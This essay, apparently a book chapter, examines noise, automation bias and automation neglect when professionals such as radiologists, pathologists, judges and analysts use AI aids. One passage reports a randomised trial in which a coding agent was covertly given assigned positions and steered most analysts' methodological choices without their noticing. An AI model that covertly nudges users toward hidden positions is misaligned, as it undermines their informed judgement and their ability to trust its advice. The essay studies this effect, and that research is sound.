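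In the cases so far, everyone saw the same figure, but a language model picks each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test that ran a clinical AI agent repeatedly on identical prompts. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of paired runs, from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off the randomness does not fully solve the problem, since *MARO* (2026) notes that outputs vary even under settings meant to make them repeatable.

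Averages can hide this variation. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked a language model twice which party each of 6,022 survey respondents should support. The model named the same party both times for 85% of respondents, but each party's share of the recommendations was almost the same in both rounds.

The wording given to an AI also affects its suggestions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays an average of 66.3. The AI's average was 52.4 with no marking scheme, 53.6 with one, and 64.0 when the prompt also included example essays. Two lecturers who set up the AI differently could therefore start from suggestions about 12 marks apart. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that even trivial changes can alter an AI's verdicts. Informal wording flipped 12% of one Llama model's verdicts,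 while each type of alteration changed only about 2% of a GPT model's. Newer and larger models tended to be steadier.

Different models can also disagree, especially on hard cases. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort the conditions in rules into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgement. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" needs only a check, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. Kappa between the models was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear material, but 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American brokerage guidance. Part of the drop occurs because kappa cannot reach 1 when two models use a label at different rates, but those different rates also reflect disagreement about when a condition needs judgement.

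Stricter instructions raised the models' agreement on the regulatory text to a kappa of between 0.55 and 0.69, but did not bring the models closer to the reference answers. Individual models were also unstable. When Rhodes reworded borderline conditions without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed its label 44% of the time, compared with 7% on control items. The four models are no longer current, but a newer one that Rhodes added disagreed with the rest even more. Professionals mostly want advice on borderline cases, where consulting different models, or wording a question to the same model differently, is most likely to give them different starting points.

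To see when such a tool adds noise, suppose every handler gives it the same weight but receives a separate figure, and that these figures vary independently of one another and of the handlers' own estimates:

new noise² = (1 − w)² × people's noise² + w² × AI's noise²

Noise rises only if the AI's noise² is more than (2 − w)/w times the people's. At a weight (w) of 0.5, the standard deviation of the AI's figures must be more than about 1.7 times that of the handlers' figures. At a weight of 1, it only has to be larger than theirs, because the handlers then adopt the AI's figures unchanged. Some tools are well within these limits. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the median standard deviation of the models' ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 across four patient scenarios, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians.

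A tool that gives different people different answers is more likely to add noise on simple cases, which people already judge alike. Suppose five handlers' own figures for a minor claim have a standard deviation of 2, and the tool's answers to them have a standard deviation of 10. If the handlers give the tool's answers a weight of 0.5, the noise rises from 2 to about 5. The same tool would reduce noise on the back-injury claim, where the handlers' standard deviation was 18.5.

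Software updates cause variation that a one-day noise audit cannot detect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) separates random differences between runs of a model from changes between its versions, which can look like noise but are systematic drift. Suppose a supplier updates the valuation tool in June and its figures for back injuries rise by 20. Handlers may agree closely in both May and July because they all use the current version, but two claimants with identical injuries may receive different offers because one applied before the update.

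## Automation bias and how often it occurs

Automation bias requires that a person had evidence that should have made them doubt the automated aid. Even good tools make mistakes that nobody could have spotted, so a valuation tool can draw five claims handlers toward a wrong figure without any of them acting unreasonably or showing automation bias.

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the wrong engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. When pilots used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

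### Errors of commission and omission

In 1998, Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case trusting the cockpit checklist instead of reading the instruments.

The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the pilots did when they shut down a working engine. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot may fail to notice a slow drift in altitude when no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. In the claims office, a handler makes a commission error by paying 140 despite the letter cancelling the operation, and an omission error by missing a duplicated bill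 because the tool normally highlights duplicates.

Lyell and colleagues found both omission and commission errors when they gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios, compared with no advice. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

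Omission errors are harder to trace because they leave no wrong recommendation on file. In a study described by The Transmitter, fifty professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have made omission errors by taking unmarked areas to be healthy, or the marks may have drawn their attention elsewhere. Six readers are too few to show which explanation is right.

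### What does not count as automation bias

Suppose the valuation tool is about right on 95 claims in 100 and a handler working alone is about right on 80. If nothing in the files separates the good figures from the bad, the handler does best by always adopting the tool's figure. This reliance is warranted, even though it will get five claims in 100 wrong. Two handlers can therefore make the same error when only one of them is biased. If both pay 140, the one whose file contained the cancellation letter should have doubted the tool, but the one whose letter had not yet arrived had no reason to.

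The letter must also be accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction with their best effort. Evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of time to find does not count. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets, which analysts sometimes approved within seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias.

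This definition assigns blame sensibly, but it produces odd measurements. An insurer that gave its handlers only two minutes per file would have less automation bias by this definition, because nobody could be expected to find the letter in that time, but it would still pay for the cancelled operations.

Anchoring need not involve an error. If the right figure is 100, a handler who moves from 80 to 95 because the screen shows 110 may be anchoring, but the move brings them closer to the right figure. Complacency concerns monitoring, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe it as detecting fewer malfunctions under automated control than under manual control. It overlaps with omission errors, since someone who has stopped watching the altimeter will miss the drift.

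An aid can also confirm a mistake the person has already made. If a handler overlooks the cancellation letter, values the claim at 140 and then sees 140 on the screen, the tool did not cause the error, although it may have discouraged the handler from checking again. This case is easy to confuse with automation bias when a study records only final answers, because in both cases the person and the AI give the same wrong answer.

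Finally, a judge who privately distrusts a risk score may follow it to avoid blame. This judge is responding to an incentive and may have judged the score's accuracy correctly. Automation neglect, the opposite error to automation bias, is giving an aid less weight than its accuracy warrants.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring anyway

Skitka and colleagues argue that automation bias occurs because people save mental effort by relying on an aid's output instead of checking properly. Other researchers attribute it to overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its performance justifies. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining to them why the aid might err still increased their trust in it.

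Jovchevski and colleagues use these explanations to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, like a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine without glancing at the instruments. In the strong form, they follow it after attending to that evidence, like a pilot who reads the instruments and still shuts down the wrong engine. The operators of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 may have shown the strong form. They had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still acted on its threat classifications, and the missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

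Some of the clearest evidence for the strong form comes from a game rather than professional work. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked players to predict from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then decide whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

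It is debatable whether such deference is a bias. A pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis and knows that the AI has a good record may be right to switch to its answer, even if the answer is wrong this time. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the right level of trust depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges a gig worker creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain few gig workers, but still accepts its "high risk" label because the AI has usually been accurate.

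The reply is convincing for this loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the AI about this applicant. It is less convincing for someone with only a weak hunch and no reason to think the AI is worse than usual on the case. For that person, deferring could be the better policy, and one wrong result would not prove otherwise.

### Why deferring might be wrong in itself

A professional who does not bother to look at available evidence is negligent. Jovchevski and colleagues think the strong form of automation bias needs a different explanation, because the person did look. In one of their examples, an AI labels a lung nodule benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient is a heavy smoker, and knows that both are warning signs. If the radiologist concludes that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient anyway, the radiologist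 has acted against their own belief. On one common view of autonomy, which requires people to act on a consistent set of beliefs, the radiologist has not acted autonomously.

The authors accept that this argument does not apply to a radiologist who is simply unsure. For such cases they look at behaviour over time. Autonomy requires a capacity to revise beliefs, and someone who repeatedly abandons correct judgements in favour of the system's mistakes, without ever trusting it less, may not be exercising that capacity. They also argue that workplaces contribute to the problem, because people may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide if their organisation treats the system's output as the standard and makes them justify every departure from it.

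Their second objection concerns the people affected by the decision. Organisations keep a human involved in serious decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons specific to each case. A doctor who says "the system is usually right" gives a reason to trust the system without addressing this patient's nodule.

A patient might reply that an accurate diagnosis matters more than an independent one. The paper's position is partly consistent with this, since it allows deference to systems that reliably and significantly outperform people on tasks that people cannot check. The remaining disagreement is about cases where the doctor has found evidence against the AI's conclusion. The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide in these cases, because it may be much less reliable on them than on average. The doctor needs to know how often the AI is right when a nodule has spiky edges and the patient smokes.

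### Counting right answers that turn wrong

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to record people's answers before and after they see the AI's, and count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed the medical research in 2012, called these changes negative consultations. This method does not count mistakes that people had already made before seeing the advice, even if the AI made the same ones. But it counts only commission errors, and it does not show whether the person had good reason to doubt the advice.

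The result also depends on the cases in the study, because the count is a product of three numbers:

automation bias rate = a × b × c

Here a is the share of cases where the AI is wrong, b is the share of those where the person would have been right alone, and c is the share of those where the person switches to the AI's wrong answer. If a is 10%, b is 80% and c is 50%, the rate is 4%. If the same people use a tool that is wrong three times as often, the rate rises to 12%, although they are no more easily misled. Only c measures how easily wrong advice misleads people who would have been right.

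In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a real AI and were highly accurate on about half the images and noticeably off on the rest. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing to be reliable, so the study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

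The 28 experts each assessed 20 images with the AI, making 560 estimates in total. In 67 of these, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, having been on the other side two weeks earlier. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates.

The 7% figure is therefore a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so it does not mean that experts followed 7% of the AI's wrong advice. Among estimates where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share that became wrong must have been higher than 7%.

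The lung pathology study by Guo and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of denominator matters. Of the 93 assisted diagnoses that matched the AI's mistake, 81 came from pathologists who had also been wrong on the same case without the AI, so the AI may have caused the other 12 mistakes.

| The 12 mistakes as a share of | Number of readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
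| Readings where the AI was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| Readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right alone | At most 39 | At least 31% |

Excluding 81 of the 120 readings leaves 39, which is an upper limit because some of those diagnoses may also have been wrong without the AI. Someone could therefore cite the same 12 mistakes to claim that automation bias is almost absent, or that it affects about a third of the people exposed to it. A hospital needs the first rate to work out how many patients are affected, while the last is the one to use for judging whether pathologists can resist a wrong suggestion.

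Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues found in other areas of medicine, and take this as a sign that the effect is robust. But the rate depends on how much wrong advice each study contained, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also cite a meta-analysis of medical studies by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. That increase is relative to people who did not receive wrong advice, so it cannot be compared with the 7%.

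The tumour-cell experiment's 7% rate of automation bias could be too high or too low. Everyone worked without the AI first, and no group repeated the task without it, so some of the 38 reversals may be occasion noise. An expert who estimated 27% the first time could have estimated 23% two weeks later without any help. The experiment could also have missed some automation bias, because it counted any estimate on the right side of 25% as correct. If the true figure is 40% and an expert goes from 40% to 70% because the AI shows 80%, the estimate becomes much worse but still counts as correct.

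### Time pressure and experience

For half the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. The table gives errors in percentage points from the true figure. The last row gives the weight on the AI's prediction in a statistical model that relates each final estimate to the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's prediction.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
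| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that turned wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI reduced the average error both with and without time pressure. Time pressure did not make experts abandon right answers more often, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference in severity could be due to chance.

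The evidence that experts rely more on the AI when hurried is stronger. Reliance was also measured by how far the expert's final estimate had moved from their earlier one, relative to its remaining distance from the AI's. Average reliance on this measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

But this second measure ignores direction. Suppose an expert says 40%, the AI shows 60%, and the expert's second estimate is 20%. The expert has moved away from the AI, but the measure gives a reliance of 0.33. Any random change in an estimate over the two weeks therefore counts as reliance, and hurried estimates probably vary more. The weights in the table account for direction, and they also rose.

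Experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI. The model's reliance score fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale, from under 5 years to over 15. Only two participants had under 5 years, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied more. Rosbach and colleagues point out that lower reliance is not necessarily better, because experienced people may also ignore good advice.

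### How general the effect is

Other studies differ on whether experience protects against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong AI recommendations on mammograms. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots made more omission errors. One possible explanation is that experience helps people recognise bad advice but does little to make them look for problems the aid has not flagged.

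Experience may also change how people use an AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test. The participants chose how much to delegate, so differences between the people who delegated more and those who delegated less could also explain these results.

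Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies of AI systems that support analysis and decisions, many of which explain their recommendations. The results conflicted even among similar systems. For example, where the AI made one recommendation for the user to accept or reject, findings differed on whether experts in the field followed it too readily.

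Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the studies are measuring different things. Many describe their tasks poorly, leave out the context of real work, or test people other than the intended users. A student sorting invented loan applications has much less knowledge to draw on in doubting the AI than a loan officer doing familiar work. They also note that overloaded users sometimes follow the AI to avoid effort and sometimes stop using it altogether, and that nobody yet understands what makes the difference.

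Wrong advice has misled pilots, radiologists, pathologists and medical students, so automation bias can affect experts as well as novices, and in more than one profession. No single rate applies to all these groups, because the rate varies with the AI's errors, the user's ability and how much work it takes to check the advice.

### When there is no right answer

Many professional judgements have no correct answer that AI advice could lead someone to abandon. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial involving such a judgement. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals who estimate the effects of programmes and policies to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. Working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the analysts had to estimate how much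 the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
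| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned position.

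On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports this as an effect of 72 percentage points. If 86% of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14% do when it favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. An effect of this size would mean that analysts followed the agent about 58% of the time. The estimate is also less precise, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

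The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The cooperative's board had set the minimum productivity improvement that would make the service worthwhile, so an analyst's estimate largely implied what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the four randomly assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

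These results do not fit the definition of automation bias, because both options were defensible and the analysts had no evidence that should have led them to reject the agent's choice. They may have heard a good argument and accepted it, as they might from a colleague. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, so many analysts probably had no view to change. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed.

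It can be reasonable to be persuaded by honest arguments, but the analysts mostly heard the arguments for one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, most of them would apparently have accepted the opposite argument. Their choices would have depended less on the coin flip if they had heard the best case for both options first.

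When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons, not where the reasons came from, so the analysts who left out the agent were not necessarily hiding its influence or unaware of it. But their explanations are a poor record of how they reached their decisions. The Transmitter describes a similar gap among estate agents. Manipulated asking prices shifted their valuations as much as students', but the estate agents largely denied the influence, while the students admitted it.

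The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the agent was instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, though neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Using the agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

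Such influence can increase or reduce noise, depending on whether everyone's agent favours the same options. Suppose that 86% of analysts choose whichever of two options their agent favours. If all the agents favour the same option, two randomly chosen analysts make the same choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If a separate coin flip determines which option each agent favours, they match half the time. Over four independent decisions, the chance that they match on every one is about 33% when the agents favour the same options and 6% when coin flips determine what each agent favours. Random differences between agents could therefore create disagreement among professionals who had previously agreed.

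People who use the same model are more likely to lean the same way. In the trial, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned position, according to KIberblick. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports similar evidence. It gave two coding agents data that many teams of social scientists had already used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human researchers' estimates varied with their own views on immigration, but the agents' estimates barely changed when their instructions expressed an anti-immigration view.

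This could remove some of the noise that comes from researchers' politics, but it could also make a debatable choice of method look settled. A government that commissioned ten teams, all using the same agent, might treat their agreement as ten independent confirmations when much of it came from one model's tendencies.

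## When professionals discount or override the AI

Professionals sometimes underweight or reject good AI advice. Like automation bias, this can waste the benefit of an accurate AI. The best evidence on the subject, an experiment with radiologists, revealed a second problem that is harder to notice.

### An accurate AI that did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability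 that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. Before starting, they learned how it worked and how it had performed against other radiologists, and they saw its output on fifty example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. But when the standard was the participants' own pooled readings, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of them. The findings about AI assistance held under both standards.

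Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help them, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

AI assistance did not change average accuracy because its gains and losses cancelled out. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate. People who combine information correctly should not, on average, do worse when they have more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

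### Counting evidence too little, and counting it twice

Their model works with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more common the evidence is among patients who have the finding than among those who don't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence factor) + d × (log odds from own reading)

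A person who combines the two perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. The paper uses "automation bias" in a purely numerical sense, to mean that b is larger than d. The weight b measures how much of the AI's evidence someone adds to their own, which is different from w, the measure of how far they move toward the AI's figure.

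Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight (b = 0.26).

The second mistake is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's answer and one's own as independent evidence when both are based on the same facts. Here, the radiologist's and the AI's answers were both based on the same X-ray. A model in which radiologists overlooked this overlap fitted their answers much better than two models in which they accounted for it.

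Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with the finding, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI also shows 40%. If its figure comes entirely from the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the figure as fresh evidence counts the shadow twice and multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, or 80%.

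| Basis of the AI's 40% | Correct answer | Answer if the AI's evidence counts in full | Answer with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| A separate, independent sign | 80% | 80% | 53% |

With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist reaches 53% in both cases. Neglect reduces the double counting in the first row but does not eliminate it. If the radiologist orders follow-up for anything above 50%, this patient will have tests that no new evidence supports.

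Double counting can even move people in the wrong direction. A radiologist might put the probability of a finding at 60% because of a clear shadow, then see that the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is three times the base rate, it looks like further evidence for the finding. But the AI normally gives a much higher figure when a shadow is that clear, so the 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

According to the model, double counting would push people the wrong way in 22.5% of the readings. In those readings, AI assistance increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.042, compared with an overall average distance of 0.22. In the quarter of readings where the model predicted a benefit, assistance reduced the distance by 0.095. Radiologists did revise downward when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so the researchers rejected the explanation that radiologists only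 ever revise upward, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed finding.

### Why neglect alone does no harm

A professional whose only error is giving the AI too little weight adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. For example, a radiologist might start at 40%, order follow-up above 50%, and reach 70% by using the AI's new evidence in full. Counting half of that evidence gives about 56%, which is enough to correctly change the decision. Counting a quarter gives about 48%, which leaves the decision unchanged. The radiologist may lose some or all of the AI's benefit but never does worse than without it.

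Giving the AI too much weight is different because people can overshoot. If the evidence justified raising the radiologist's estimate only from 40% to 45%, counting that evidence three times would raise it to about 55% and trigger an unnecessary follow-up. Signal dependence neglect is dangerous for a similar reason. When the AI repeats what the radiologist already knows, the estimate should not change, so giving the AI's figure even a small weight moves it too far.

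"Worse" here describes decisions across many patients with the same evidence, since a well-founded change of mind can still be wrong for one patient. The proof also assumes that d is exactly 1, but the estimate is 0.88, so the radiologists slightly discounted their own evidence as well, which could cause some harm by itself.

Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. In the table, counting the AI's evidence in full corrects the answer in the second row but raises the answer in the first from 53% to 80%. Radiologists would need to know how much of the AI's evidence is new to them, and they can't learn that from a probability on a screen. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, because radiologists combined the evidence so poorly, most cases would be better left to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

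### Algorithm aversion

The experiment measured automation neglect but did not establish its cause. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. People seemed to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

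Aversion to AI does not explain the radiologists' behaviour especially well, as few of them thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people give too little weight to information gathered by others, whether or not a machine is involved. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it, but those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more.

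### Risk scores in court

A radiologist in the experiment could move part of the way toward the AI's assessment. A judge who must either release or detain a defendant has no halfway option, so disagreeing with the AI means overriding its recommendation. American courts have used statistical risk scores for many years, though most are simple point systems, not modern machine learning.

Algorithmic risk scores have had a small effect. In a laboratory study described in the review *Man and machine*, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The review also covers the first field trial to randomly assign risk assessments to real court cases, 1,891 in all. Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes in predicting reoffending as judges who did not see it. The review found no sign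 that judges rely too much on risk scores.

A later analysis of the same tool found that its recommendations were needlessly harsh and less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions. The trial therefore doesn't show that the judges failed to use good advice, and following the tool more closely might have made their decisions worse.

#### Virginia: sentencing

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. They compared offenders eligible and ineligible for an assessment, before and after the state introduced the tool. They also compared people whose scores were just above or below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation.

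The scores did influence judges. Offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Sentences fell for low scorers and rose for high scorers, leaving the overall rate of imprisonment unchanged, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

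Judges' overrides favoured young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young offenders received high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the scores, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders', but it rose by 4. Whether the overrides improved sentencing depends on whether a sentence should reflect only the risk of another crime.

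#### Kentucky: bail before and after a recommendation

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Kentucky's bail judges already had access to defendants' risk levels. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Using a sample of about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation.

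The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had not previously looked at the risk levels, but Albright attributes most of it to the recommendation. The 46% figure implies that judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half the cases. They could do so with only a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk".

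The results don't show whether the judges' overrides were wise, but they do suggest that judges treated similar people differently when overriding the recommendations. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the gap in lenient bail grew between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

#### A mid-Atlantic city: were the overrides right?

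Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested the quality of overrides directly. They analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A lenient judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To set that preference aside, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, choosing those with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have done either, so the researchers estimated it from judges who released nearly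 everyone at a given level of risk. This was possible because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

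The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar on the information it used, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

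### How overrides bring noise back

Every judge sees the same risk score for a given defendant, so their decisions would not differ if they all followed it. Differences return when judges override the score for reasons of their own. One judge may release high-risk defendants who have jobs, while another detains low-risk defendants who live in another state. Two defendants with the same score and circumstances then receive different decisions depending on who hears the case, which is pattern noise.

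The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit this description. Angelova and colleagues built a formula that used the information available to the algorithm to predict each group of judges' release decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the formula that imitated them, much like the clinicians in Goldberg's study of personality tests. Their reaction to an unrelated violent case is occasion noise, because the same defendant might have gone free a week earlier.

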